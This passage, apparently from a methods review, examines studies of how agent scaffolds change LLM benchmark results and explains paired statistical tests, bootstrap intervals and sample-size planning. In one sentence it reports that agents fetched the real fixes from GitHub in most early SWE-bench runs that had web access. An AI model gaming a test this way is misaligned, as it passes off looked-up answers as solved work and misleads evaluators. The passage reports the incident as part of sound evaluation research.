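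Both arms used the same loop, so the gain comes from the information in the prompt, not from execution structure. The evidence is moderate. The interval includes zero if either of two models is left out, and the study did not match the random draws between the arms or record what the plans' author knew about the tasks. If the author had seen the solutions, the gain would overstate what ordinary planning can achieve.

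The gain also provides little evidence about automatic planning. When the models wrote their own plans, three of the four had lower estimated success than with prewritten plans, although the differences were uncertain. Wei's planning gain would combine the value of having a plan with the model's ability to write one, and a control with shuffled words could help separate the two.

To compare plans with the final check, Zhang and colleagues put a dollar value on each outcome. If a correct result is worth $V$ and a false pass costs $L$, the net value of a component is

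$$V\,\Delta P + L\,\Delta F - \Delta C$$

where $\Delta P$ is the increase in the success rate, $\Delta F$ the decrease in the false-pass rate and $\Delta C$ the added cost of running the model. On tasks that involve changes such as refunds, with $V$ averaged over three values, plans were worth \$1.97 per task and the check \$1.53 when a false pass cost \$2. When it cost \$200, plans were worth \$35 and the check \$97. So the more valuable component depends on the cost of a mistake.

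The figure of \$1.53 also overstates the check's value. Runs with the check had a success rate 6.6 points higher on these tasks, but this was due to chance, since the check acted after the agent had finished. Without this difference, the check's value falls to \$0.96, so more than a third of the original figure came from comparing separate runs. The ranking stays the same. Applying the check to the same finished runs would have avoided the error.

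Other work divides credit between the model and the scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* splits the variance of scores across many pairs into three parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) = V_{\text{model}} + V_{\text{scaffold}} + V_{\text{interaction}}$$

Zhang and colleagues argue that for long tasks and models of similar ability, the scaffold and interaction variance together exceed the model variance. This sum assigns the whole interaction to the scaffold. Suppose one model scores 60 in scaffold $A$ and 40 in scaffold $B$, while another scores 40 and 60. Both models and both scaffolds average 50, so all the variance is interaction. Changing either the scaffold or the model shifts the score by 20 points, so there is no more reason to credit the scaffold than the model.

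Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, assign such effects to the pair. They combined four scaffolds with several models on six benchmarks and measured valid completion separately from the task score. A run completes validly if it ends normally and leaves a result that the grader can read, whether or not the result is correct. For model $m$ and scaffold $h$, the interaction residual is

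$$\Delta_{m,h} = v_{m,h} - v_{m,\cdot} - v_{\cdot,h} + v_{\cdot,\cdot}$$

where $v$ is the valid completion rate and a dot marks an average over all models or scaffolds. A positive residual means that the pair completes more runs than the two averages predict.

The residuals can cancel across benchmarks. Kimi K2.7 in the Codex CLI scaffold had a residual of −17.6 points on a set of long programming tasks and +14.4 on tasks with very long contexts. Its average over all six benchmarks was +0.1, which would suggest no interaction. The residuals also depend on which other models and scaffolds are in the study, because these determine the averages used to calculate them.

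Measuring completion separately helps locate a failure, but it does not identify the cause. On ClawMark, a benchmark of office work that lasts several simulated days, Kimi completed every run validly in Codex CLI but scored 12 out of 100. In DeepAgents, it completed 53% of runs validly and scored 59. Zhang and colleagues looked for an explanation in responses where the model's reasoning mentioned an action but the response contained neither an action nor visible text. These occurred in 7% of Codex CLI runs, none of the DeepAgents runs, and 41% of runs in a third scaffold, Pi CLI, where Kimi also scored 12.

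The missing actions can explain very little of the 47-point gap, because within both Codex CLI and Pi CLI, the affected runs scored less than 1.3 points below the others. Each scaffold kept its own prompts, tools and recovery rules, and any of these could have caused the gap. Finding out which would require changing them one at a time with the same model.

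## Scaffold effects measured with live calls to the same model

In most published scaffold comparisons, each scaffold makes its own calls to the model. The reported differences indicate how large an effect a comparison on shared outputs would have to detect, but they also include random variation between the separate calls, which only some of the studies measured.

### Changing the scaffold or just running it again

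Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified. They repeated many of the runs with nothing changed and used these reruns as a baseline for judging differences between scaffolds. Every model attempted the 45 tasks that human annotators had expected to take more than an hour, and four models also attempted 445 of the others. The agents had no web access because, in early trials that allowed it, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the real fix from GitHub in 71% of runs.

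On the 45 hard tasks, two runs of the same model typically gave different results on 13% of tasks, whether they used the same scaffold or different ones. Changing the model raised this to 26%. A team that compared two scaffolds once on these tasks would therefore see about six differences, about as many as if it ran one scaffold twice.

If each scaffold reliably won its own set of tasks, the same disagreements would recur across runs, with the same winners. Liu and Han checked this with two Qwen models, using the tasks on which a pair of scaffolds disagreed in both of two runs. The same scaffold won both times on 5 of these 12 tasks. When they compared the two models in one scaffold, the same model won both times on 10 of 15 tasks.

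The table gives the differences in success rate on the other 445 tasks, in percentage points with 90% intervals. The Claude Opus 5.5 row covers only the 391 tasks that all three scaffolds completed.

| Model | Claude Code minus mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code minus OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent minus OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −1.8 (−4.7 to 1.1) | 2.9 (−0.3 to 6.1) | 4.7 (1.6 to 7.8) |
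| Qwen3.8-27B | −1.4 (−3.7 to 1.0) | 7.9 (4.8 to 10.9) | 9.2 (6.1 to 12.3) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.6 (0.0 to 3.2) | −0.2 (−1.8 to 1.4) | −1.8 (−3.2 to −0.4) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.0 (0.4 to 3.9) | 1.8 (0.2 to 3.5) | −0.3 (−1.7 to 1.2) |

OpenCode's large deficit with Qwen3.8-27B is probably due to how it handles responses that reach the output limit. Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode does not. In OpenCode, 34 runs ended this way, and 33 of them failed. Raising the limit on the affected tasks increased successes from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, though the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.076). An output cache would suit a test of this difference, because two scaffolds that differed only in whether they prompt the model to continue would share every output until the first response that hit the limit.

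OpenCode trails in some comparisons, but with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks (90% interval 7 to 23). Its lead on the larger set was less than 2 points.

A difference between scaffolds that is statistically significant in one run can be much smaller in another. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, with a p-value of 0.024 after correction for multiple comparisons. Averaged over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

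Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands with two models on 50 command-line tasks, once per combination, for 300 runs in total. With the same model, the scaffolds' success rates differed by 0 to 8 points. The largest gap was with MiniMax M2.5, where Goose succeeded on 38% of tasks and OpenCode on 46%. The 95% interval for that gap is 0 to 18 points, and 50 tasks are too few to make it much narrower. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time, while 445 tasks would be enough to detect a 5-point difference about 80% of the time.

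Many real improvements are probably smaller than that. If two arms disagree on 7% of tasks, about the rate for reruns on the larger set, we need roughly 1,400 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gain. If shared outputs reduced the disagreements to 3%, about 580 tasks would be enough.

### Equal scores on different tasks

CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce a scientific result from the original paper's code and data. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.5 on a corrected version with 39 tasks. The model solved 32 tasks (82.1%) both in OpenCode and in a scaffold called CORE-Agent, but the outcomes differed on 12 tasks, so each scaffold must have solved 6 that the other failed. Nadgir and colleagues take such disagreements as a sign that scaffolds change which tasks a model can solve.

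They repeated runs only for agents in Codex CLI, so the disagreement between two runs of OpenCode or of CORE-Agent is unknown. It is possible to put limits on it, however. If a scaffold solves task $i$ with probability $p_i$, two independent runs disagree on that task with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$. For an average success rate of 82.1%, the expected total is highest when every task is equally hard:

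$$39 \times 2 \times 0.821 \times 0.179 \approx 11.5$$

If every task were equally uncertain, 12 disagreements would be ordinary for two runs of one scaffold. Wang's Beta model, in which many tasks are nearly certain successes or failures, predicts about 5.7 disagreements and only about a 1% chance of 12 or more. Liu and Han's rate of 13% would give about 5. Real benchmarks usually mix easy and hard tasks, so the two scaffolds probably did disagree more than two runs of one scaffold would.

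The model's reasoning was switched on in OpenCode and off in CORE-Agent, so the scaffold may not be the whole explanation. But the causes of failure suggest a real difference between the scaffolds. Across all the models tested, 14 of CORE-Agent's 26 failures came from a wrong metric or calculation, compared with none of OpenCode's 20. Most of OpenCode's failures were timeouts or problems installing software.

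Nadgir and colleagues also found that choosing the best of three scaffolds for each task would have solved all 39 with Opus 4.5. This is weaker evidence of a scaffold effect than it sounds, because the best of three runs of one scaffold would also beat a single run. If all the tasks were equally hard, three runs that each solved 82.1% of them would leave only 0.2 tasks unsolved by any run, on average. GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning effort showed a much clearer scaffold effect, solving 37 tasks in Codex CLI and only 20 in CORE-Agent.

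### The 28-point gap on GAIA

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered hypotheses and an analysis plan before collecting data. The study compared three scaffolds by running each with the same five models on 53 easier and 86 harder GAIA questions, with three attempts per question. ReAct is a plain loop, Planner-Actor-Rater gives the model three roles in turn, and planner-executor has the model write a complete plan before using any tools. Of 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished without a technical error.

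Switching the scaffold from ReAct to Planner-Actor-Rater raised Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on the harder questions by 28 points, from 56% to 84%. These figures exclude runs that ended after Anthropic's service returned an unexpected error code. If those runs count as wrong answers, Planner-Actor-Rater's accuracy falls to 70% and the gap to 14 points. The true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points. The error occurred in runs long enough for the software to remove earlier web addresses from the history. Long runs often involve difficult questions, so excluding them may make Planner-Actor-Rater look better than it is.

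ReAct also had different tools, including a web browser in place of the search tool that the other two scaffolds used. Starace acknowledges that comparisons with ReAct therefore mix the effects of structure and tools. The last column of the table compares the other two scaffolds, which had the same tools. All the figures are for the harder questions, with technical errors counted as wrong answers.

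| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-executor | Planner-Actor-Rater minus planner-executor (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 42.6% | 22.5% | 20.2 (11.6 to 28.7) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 2.3 (−4.7 to 9.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 69.8% | 65.5% | 4.3 (−1.6 to 10.5) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | −10.9 (−18.6 to −3.5) |
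| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | −4.3 (−8.9 to 0.8) |

Haiku did much better with the three roles and Gemini with a single plan. Both intervals exclude zero, which makes this some of the best evidence that which scaffold works best depends on the model. A test over all three scaffolds also rejected the hypothesis that scaffold effects are equal across models (p < 0.0001), although the difference in tools may have contributed to this.

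Starace's main statistic is the best scaffold's accuracy minus the worst's, and noise alone makes this gap positive. For GPT-5.5 on the harder questions, the gap was 5.8 points, with an interval from 1.9 to 13.2, but the interval for the difference between each pair of scaffolds includes zero. With that much noise, three equally good scaffolds would show a gap of about 4 points on average.

Starace's registered prediction was that at least one model would show a gap of 10 points or more on the easier questions, and Haiku's gap was 23 points. Starace also predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. This was true of the three Claude models on the easier questions once technical errors were excluded, but on the harder questions Opus had the largest gap of all.

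### Narrow leads

Zhang and colleagues compared their own scaffold, EvoX, with five others and ranked it first. EvoX succeeded on 388 of the 691 combinations of task and model (56.2%), and a minimal scaffold called Pi succeeded on 386 (55.9%). The scoring rules count a correct result as a failure if the run hit its time limit. EvoX lost 4 successes this way and Pi lost 6, so without that rule the two scaffolds would have tied at 392.

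The paper emphasises that EvoX scored 3.0 points above the average of the other five scaffolds. But that average includes Prime Agent and Codex, which scored about 50%, and a user choosing a scaffold would want to know how EvoX compares with the best alternative. The standard error of a paired difference on this many combinations is probably between 1 and 2 points, so the data cannot show whether EvoX is better than Pi.

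Scaffold makers also know best how to connect their own product to a benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. EvoX's developers checked the requests sent to each model and fixed many conditions in advance, but an independent replication would be more convincing.

The results for individual models vary more. Claude Code scored highest with Opus 5 (74.8%), Codex with GPT-6 Astra (80.2%), and EvoX with GLM-5.3 (57.8%) and Kimi K3 (61.3%). EvoX's margin over the average competitor ranged from −1.3 points with Sonnet 5 to +10.7 points with GLM-5.3. Each model's results cover only about 115 tasks, so Codex's 1.7-point lead over EvoX with GPT-6 Astra is a difference of about two tasks.

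*MedicalHarness* (Wang et al.) ran five open models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each, for 8,025 runs. The four task types were clinical calculations, searches through long patient histories, data processing and work in hospital web portals. The 95% interval for the best scaffold's lead over the second best excluded zero in only two of the 20 combinations of model and task type. In both, the best scaffold was Claude Code and the model was GPT-OSS-120B.

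Many of the differences came from whether the agent gave an answer. On questions that every scaffold answered, scores usually differed by 2 to 6 points, while the share of runs with an answer differed by up to 54 points. The scaffold ZeroClaw, running Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reached the one-hour limit in 50 of 96 runs on the calculations.

Wang and colleagues built MH-Lab, a simple scaffold, to measure the effect of switching off one feature at a time. On the web tasks, removing summaries of older history lowered Qwen's success rate by 39 points and GPT-OSS's by 17. Without summaries, the history exceeded the input limit in 67 of Qwen's 72 runs. Removing the planning tool lowered GPT-OSS's success rate by 18 points on these tasks but made no difference to Qwen's. Hiding the tools behind a search function tripled Qwen's token use on the calculations without changing its score, because the model kept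 trying to call the tools directly.

Summaries had a large effect partly because the experiment set a low input limit to make them necessary. With the models' normal limits, the commercial and open-source scaffolds wrote a summary in only 2% to 5% of runs. An output cache would be especially useful for measuring the effect of such a rare event, because two arms that differed only in summarising would be identical in the other 95% to 98% of runs. Live calls would add random differences to all of them.

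### Whether the model or the scaffold matters more

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang and colleagues also tested their claim that the scaffold often matters more than the choice between similar models. They ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs per combination:

| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
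|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The average variance between scaffolds was 18.48 squared percentage points, 7.8 times the 2.37 between models. Going from the minimal to the full scaffold raised scores by 8.5 to 13 points, which is hard to explain as noise. The ratio of 7.8 is much less certain. If reruns disagree on 7% to 13% of tasks, as Liu and Han found, noise alone would add about 1.2 to 2.2 squared points to the variance between models, at least half of the measured value. The true variance between these models could be close to zero, in which case the true ratio could be almost any large number.

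The design also makes a high ratio more likely. Zhang and colleagues chose models with nearly equal scores on a public leaderboard, then built scaffolds that ranged from one with no retries or checks to one with self-checking, error detection and rollback. This suits their claim about similar models, but the ratio would fall if the models differed more or the scaffolds differed less.

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from 9,374 runs by 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified, covering 14 models and eight scaffolds. With SWE-agent, success ranged from 15.1% for Claude 3 Opus to 66.6% for Claude 4 Sonnet, a spread of 51.5 points. Changing from SWE-agent to OpenHands added 19.4 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 3.8 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

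Much of this difference comes from the wide range of models, several of them generations apart. Within OpenHands, switching from Claude 4 Sonnet to GPT-5 raised the score by only 1.4 points, while moving Claude 4 Sonnet from SWE-agent to OpenHands raised it by 3.8 points. Whether the model or the scaffold appears to matter more can therefore depend on which models one compares.

Mehtiyev and Assunção also report that the scaffold gap shrinks as models improve, from 19.4 to 3.8 to 0.9 points over three generations of Claude. The trend is less clear than it looks from these figures, partly because the last one compares a different pair of scaffolds, OpenHands and Sonar. The 3.8-point gap, for Claude 4 Sonnet, also leaves out a third scaffold in their data, EPAM-AI, where the model solved 76.8% of tasks. Including it widens the range to 10.2 points. The data come from leaderboard submissions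 with one run per task, and the teams may have put very different amounts of work into their scaffolds.

Their second argument is that pairs of agents with the same model agreed on the outcome of 71% to 93% of tasks, while pairs with the same scaffold agreed on 47% to 88%. This measure also depends on the range of models, because two agents that solve 23% and 67% of tasks must disagree on at least 44% of them. The highest figure, 93% for Claude Opus 4.5 in two scaffolds, is about what Liu and Han's reruns of an unchanged scaffold would give.

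In *MedicalHarness*, the size of the scaffold effect relative to the model effect depended on which models were included. In the searches through patient histories, the variance between scaffolds was 0.64 times the variance between models when Wang and colleagues included all five models, and 1.45 times when they included only their three main models.

Averaged over the four types of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance in scores, the scaffold for 12%, their interaction for 12%, and differences between repeated runs for 18%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the scaffold and the interaction together explain about a quarter of the variance. However, noise between repeated runs inflates the estimated interaction. With five models, five scaffolds and three repeats, the expected inflation is 16/50 of the variance between repeats, or about 6 percentage points, so about half of the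 measured interaction could be noise.

### What counts as an equal budget

A scaffold can score higher just by using more computation, so a fair comparison needs some limit on resources. Limits on steps, tokens, money and time favour different scaffolds. Liu and Han found that Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every call, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent, so an equal step limit allows Claude Code many more tokens. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, however, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens of the three scaffolds, because it took 141 steps on average, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and its history kept growing.

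Sometimes the limits differ between scaffolds. Vats and Golev capped Goose and OpenHands at 40 turns but could not set a cap for OpenCode, which only had to finish within 15 minutes. Depending on the model, 12% to 29% of OpenCode's runs went beyond 40 turns. Unequal limits do not always matter. In Liu and Han's tests with Qwen3.8-27B on the hard tasks, OpenCode initially had less time than Claude Code. Giving it equal time removed every timeout but changed its number of successes by only one.

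Liu and Han also tried equalising budgets by cutting finished runs at the same number of tokens. As with step limits, this works only if the prompts never mentioned the budget.

The savings from using the cheaper scaffold could also pay for extra attempts. The table gives the average cost of one attempt at a hard task, calculated from Liu and Han's figures. For GLM-5.3-Flash and HY4-Preview, this cost is the mean of two runs. Costs are in Chinese yuan, except those for Claude Opus 5.5, which are in US dollars.

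| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1.95 | 1.02 | 0.54 | 3.6 |
| HY4-Preview | 2.64 | 3.67 | 2.02 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 1.08 |

With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code solved 41 of 90 tasks over two runs and OpenCode solved 36. If OpenCode attempted each task twice and its two runs disagreed on 13% of tasks, the typical rate for reruns, at least one attempt would succeed on about 46% of tasks. That would match Claude Code's rate at roughly half the cost, provided the correct attempt could always be identified. With a fallible test, the gain would be smaller.

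### Charging for stored outputs

When arms share an output cache, the cost of every call in the first run is recorded, but cache hits in the second run are free. In the six-call example, the testing arm would be billed for only four calls and seem a third cheaper than the plain arm, although a user would have to pay for all six. The cache should therefore store each output's original token counts and duration, and both should count toward the totals of every arm that reads the output.

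Ignoring how long the original calls took can change which tasks an arm solves. Suppose a run has a limit of 900 seconds and its first 20 calls took 15 seconds each. If the second arm gets those outputs instantly, it has 300 more seconds to finish the task. The scaffold's clock should advance by the recorded duration on every cache hit.

Token counts also have to be measured the same way in every arm. Vats and Golev report that with Qwen 3.6 Plus, OpenCode used 1,147,740 tokens per solved task and Goose used 28,142, a 40-fold difference. But Goose's figure is equivalent to about 750 tokens per turn, compared with about 26,000 for OpenCode. Since even mini-SWE-agent's short instructions use 800 tokens per call, Goose's total almost certainly leaves out most of the text that an agent resends at every step. Vats and Golev took that total from a field that does not separate input from output,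 and they mention accounting differences as one possible cause of the gap. OpenCode and OpenHands, whose totals they calculated in the same way, differed by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.8.

A total token count is also a poor guide to price when most of the input comes from a provider prompt cache. GLM-5.3-Flash's vendor charges 28.7% of the full input price for cached tokens, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's charges 3.3%. When Liu and Han recalculated each model's costs at the other vendor's prices, the costs changed but the order of the three scaffolds stayed the same.

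Provider prompt caches can also carry over from one arm to the next. If both arms begin with the same 10,000 tokens, those tokens are billed at full price in the first arm but may already be cached for the second. If cached tokens cost 3.3% of the full price, the second arm saves the equivalent of 9,670 full-price tokens. That is about 6% of the input cost of a run with 100 calls that each reread 50,000 cached tokens, but it could be most of the cost of a run with two calls. Alternating which arm goes first balances the advantage over many tasks. Researchers can also remove the advantage from the cost figures by pricing each run as if it had started with an empty provider cache.

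## Analysing and reporting results from few runs

In the 500-task example, a final check adds 4 percentage points. With shared outputs, the discordant tasks (those that only one scaffold solves) split about 25 to 5 in favour of the checking scaffold. With independent outputs, they split about 135 to 115. A significance test calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

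### McNemar's test

McNemar's test is the standard choice for paired pass/fail results. It uses only the discordant tasks, because a task that both scaffolds solve or both fail does not favour either one. If the scaffolds were equally good, each discordant task would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. For $b$ wins and $c$ losses, the exact version of the test gives

$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

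with a maximum of 1. A split of 25 to 5 has a p-value of about 0.0003. A split of 135 to 115 has one of about 0.2, so two equally good scaffolds would produce a gap this large about one time in five. The 95% confidence intervals, which extend 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, show the same contrast. With shared outputs the gain is between 1.9 and 6.1 points, and with independent outputs it is between −2.2 and 10.2.

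The exact McNemar test is slightly too cautious, because a small number of wins and losses can produce only a few different p-values. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, prefer the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. For 5 wins and no losses, the exact p-value is 0.063 and the mid-p value is 0.031. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, simulated 500-question benchmarks with differences that a test should detect 80% of the time. The exact test typically detected them 76% of the time and the mid-p version 79%.

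Either the exact version of McNemar's test or the common large-sample version is acceptable if the researcher picks it before seeing the results. The choice can decide whether a difference is significant at the 0.05 level. In an example from Kotawala, two models were 0.46 points apart on 10,042 questions, and the large-sample version gave p = 0.049 while the exact version gave p = 0.054.

### The same check on 50 tasks

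Many agent benchmarks have far fewer than 500 tasks. The table shows the smallest split that is significant at the 5% level in the exact test, given the expected number of discordant tasks.

| Tasks | Outputs | Expected discordant tasks | Smallest significant split | Gap in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Shared | 30 | 21 to 9 | 2.4 points |
| 500 | Independent | 250 | 141 to 109 | 6.4 points |
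| 50 | Shared | 3 | None | – |
| 50 | Independent | 25 | 18 to 7 | 22 points |

With 50 tasks and shared outputs, if only three tasks are discordant (solved by one scaffold but not the other) and all three favour the same scaffold, the p-value is 0.25. Significance at the 0.05 level requires at least six discordant tasks, all in the same direction. The number of discordant tasks varies between comparisons, but the check's effect would reach significance in only about one comparison in 40. Even a check that never made a correct answer wrong would have to correct about 15% of all runs to have an 80% chance of a significant result.

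Researchers can work out what differences their test could detect before spending anything. For each plausible number of discordant pairs, *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark with 45 scenarios, lists the smallest significant split and the effect that the test would detect 80% of the time. A non-significant result on a benchmark this small is very weak evidence that the scaffolds don't differ.

### The paired bootstrap

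McNemar's test requires a single pass or fail from each arm on each task. For partial scores or several draws per task, a researcher can use the paired bootstrap, which resamples whole tasks, as in the PHREEQC experiment, and averages the per-task differences between the two arms' mean scores.

Resampling tasks with both arms' scores kept together preserves the benefit of pairing. Wang compared two training runs of a model on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Resampling each run's tasks separately showed no meaningful difference between the runs. With the paired bootstrap, the difference was 1.7 standard errors from zero, and averaging each task's score over five successive versions of the model raised this to 3.5.

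The bootstrap is unreliable when the two arms get different results on only a few tasks. If one arm wins 4 tasks out of 50 and loses none, the bootstrap interval excludes zero, starting at 2 points, but the exact p-value is 0.125. Almost every resample contains at least one of the four wins, and none can contain a loss because the original data has none. Intervals based on the normal distribution have a similar weakness. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that these intervals are suitable for benchmarks with thousands of examples but not for small, specialised ones.

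### Keeping draws and related tasks together

The analysis must group draws by task. Suppose the check always turns failure into success on the same three tasks out of 50 and changes nothing else. Ten draws per task produce 500 pairs of results, with 30 wins and no losses. A researcher who entered all 30 wins into McNemar's test would get a p-value of about two in a billion. But the check helps on only three tasks, and a split of 3 to 0 has a p-value of 0.25. The ten draws show that the check reliably helps on those three tasks, but they add no evidence about other tasks.

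Related tasks need the same treatment. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) examined DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The standard error was three times larger after allowing for the similarity of questions about the same passage. Issues from the same repository could have a similar effect in a programming benchmark. If so, the bootstrap should resample whole repositories.

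The number of questions needed to compare two arms depends on whether the difference between them clusters, not just on whether their scores do. In one of Kotawala's comparisons, two models were 6.6 points apart on a test with 14 subjects. If the questions were independent, 432 would have been enough to detect this gap. But most of the gap came from a few subjects, and allowing for this raised the requirement to 13,621 questions, more than the test contained.

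### What three runs can show

Many teams run each scaffold three times and report the mean and standard deviation of the totals. Suppose a developer generates three independent caches, runs both scaffolds on each, and finds gains of 3, 4 and 5 points. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation $s$ is 1. With so few values, $s$ is itself very uncertain, so the 95% interval uses the t distribution:

$$4 \pm 4.30 \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}} = 4 \pm 2.5$$

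The multiplier of 4.30 replaces the usual 1.96. The table gives the multipliers for other numbers of runs, assuming the totals are normally distributed.

| Runs | 95% t multiplier | Half-width of the interval for the mean | 95% range for the true standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | $9.0s$ | $0.45s$ to $32s$ |
| 3 | 4.30 | $2.5s$ | $0.52s$ to $6.3s$ |
| 5 | 2.78 | $1.2s$ | $0.60s$ to $2.9s$ |
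| 10 | 2.26 | $0.7s$ | $0.69s$ to $1.8s$ |

After three runs, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about half the observed one to more than six times as large. Three similar totals are therefore weak evidence that a scaffold is consistent.

The individual task results contain much more information than the three totals. Wang compares two ways to estimate run-to-run noise from five runs on 100 questions. One uses the spread of the five totals, and the other measures the spread within each question and combines the 100 results. In a simulation where every question had a 50% chance of success, the variance of the first estimate was about 500 times that of the second. That case is unusually favourable to the second method, but its advantage should be large on any benchmark with many tasks.

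The developer with three caches should therefore average the three differences for each task and bootstrap the 500 averages. If every task had the same expected gain, the interval would be about 4 ± 1.2 points, half as wide as the one from the three totals. The totals are still worth reporting because the task-level calculation is valid only if the tasks within a run are independent, and they are not when a fault, such as a change to the model, affects the whole run.

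### How many tasks and how many draws

The number of tasks to run depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Let $\delta$ be that difference and $\sigma_D$ the standard deviation of the difference on one task, so the standard error over $N$ tasks is $\sigma_D/\sqrt{N}$. An observed difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of exceeding this threshold, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors above it. Therefore $\delta = 2.80\,\sigma_D/\sqrt{N}$, or

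$$N = \left(\frac{2.80\,\sigma_D}{\delta}\right)^2 \approx \frac{7.85\,\sigma_D^2}{\delta^2}$$

Detecting the check's 4-point gain takes about 290 tasks with shared outputs ($\sigma_D^2 = 0.0584$) and about 2,450 with independent outputs ($\sigma_D^2 = 0.4984$). On 500 tasks, the chance of a significant result is 96% with shared outputs and 24% with independent ones.

With $K$ draws per task, $\sigma_D^2$ becomes $\omega^2 + \tau^2/K$, where $\omega^2$ is the data variance of the difference and $\tau^2$ is its prediction variance. Miller gives this formula for arms that draw their outputs independently. Sharing outputs usually makes $\tau^2$ smaller.

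In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one draw to ten lowers the detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Miller uses 1/9 for $\omega^2$, but the stated assumptions give 1/12, which corrects the figures to 12.9 and 6.8.

If a team can afford a fixed number of runs $B = NK$, the variance of the mean difference is

$$\frac{\omega^2 + \tau^2/K}{N} = \frac{K\omega^2 + \tau^2}{B}$$

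This is smallest at $K = 1$, so a new task is always at least as useful as a repeat of an old one. Repeats become worthwhile when new tasks take extra resources to prepare. If preparing a task takes as many resources as $c$ runs, the best number of draws per task is $\sqrt{c\,\tau^2/\omega^2}$. For example, if $c = 4$ and the prediction variance $\tau^2$ is four times the data variance $\omega^2$, the best number is four.

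Teams also need repeats when they run out of tasks, but the benefit varies. If the check has the same expected gain of 4 points on every task, then $\omega^2$ is zero and ten draws reduce the standard error from 1.1 points to 0.3. If the task alone determines whether the check helps, then $\tau^2$ is zero and repeats do not reduce the standard error. Two draws per task on a sample of tasks are enough for a first estimate of which case is closer.

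*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that the choice of questions explained 80% of the variance in accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Its planning method therefore used the budget for new questions first and varied the prompts only when no questions remained. That result applies to individual scores. Comparing two scaffolds on the same questions removes much of the variance due to the questions, so repeats are more useful for measuring the difference between them.

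Adding tasks reduces the noise in a score less if the new tasks resemble the old ones. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) studied maths problems generated from templates. With a fixed set of 20 templates, going from 5 to 10 problems per template lowered the standard deviation of the score by only about 2%. Adding new templates would have lowered it much more.

If the conclusion applies only to the tasks in the benchmark, only the prediction variance matters. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many complete runs this case requires. With independent outputs and the median standard deviation they report, 1.5 points, each scaffold needs 9 runs to detect a difference of 2 points and 36 to detect a difference of 1 point. By the same formula, three runs per scaffold can detect a difference of about 3.4 points.

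As with Sharma's paired seeds, a correlation of $\rho$ between the two scaffolds' totals multiplies these numbers by $1-\rho$. The calculation assumes that the researcher already knows the standard deviation. For a 10-point difference the formula gives only one run per scaffold, but the researcher cannot estimate the spread between totals from one run.

### One cache is one random draw

If a developer runs both scaffolds ten times from one complete cache, and the tools behave identically each time, the measured gain will be the same every time. The standard deviation is zero because the model's outputs were generated only once. This shows that the replay works, but a new cache could give a different gain. In the 500-task example, gains measured on separately generated caches would have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points.

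Repeats will vary if the scaffolds make live calls after the divergence point, but usually less than complete runs do, because every repeat starts from the same stored outputs.

Comparisons between models would be somewhat uncertain even if each model always gave the same answers. In an example from Wang, two such models answer 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly. Another equally good set of 100 questions could easily reverse their order.

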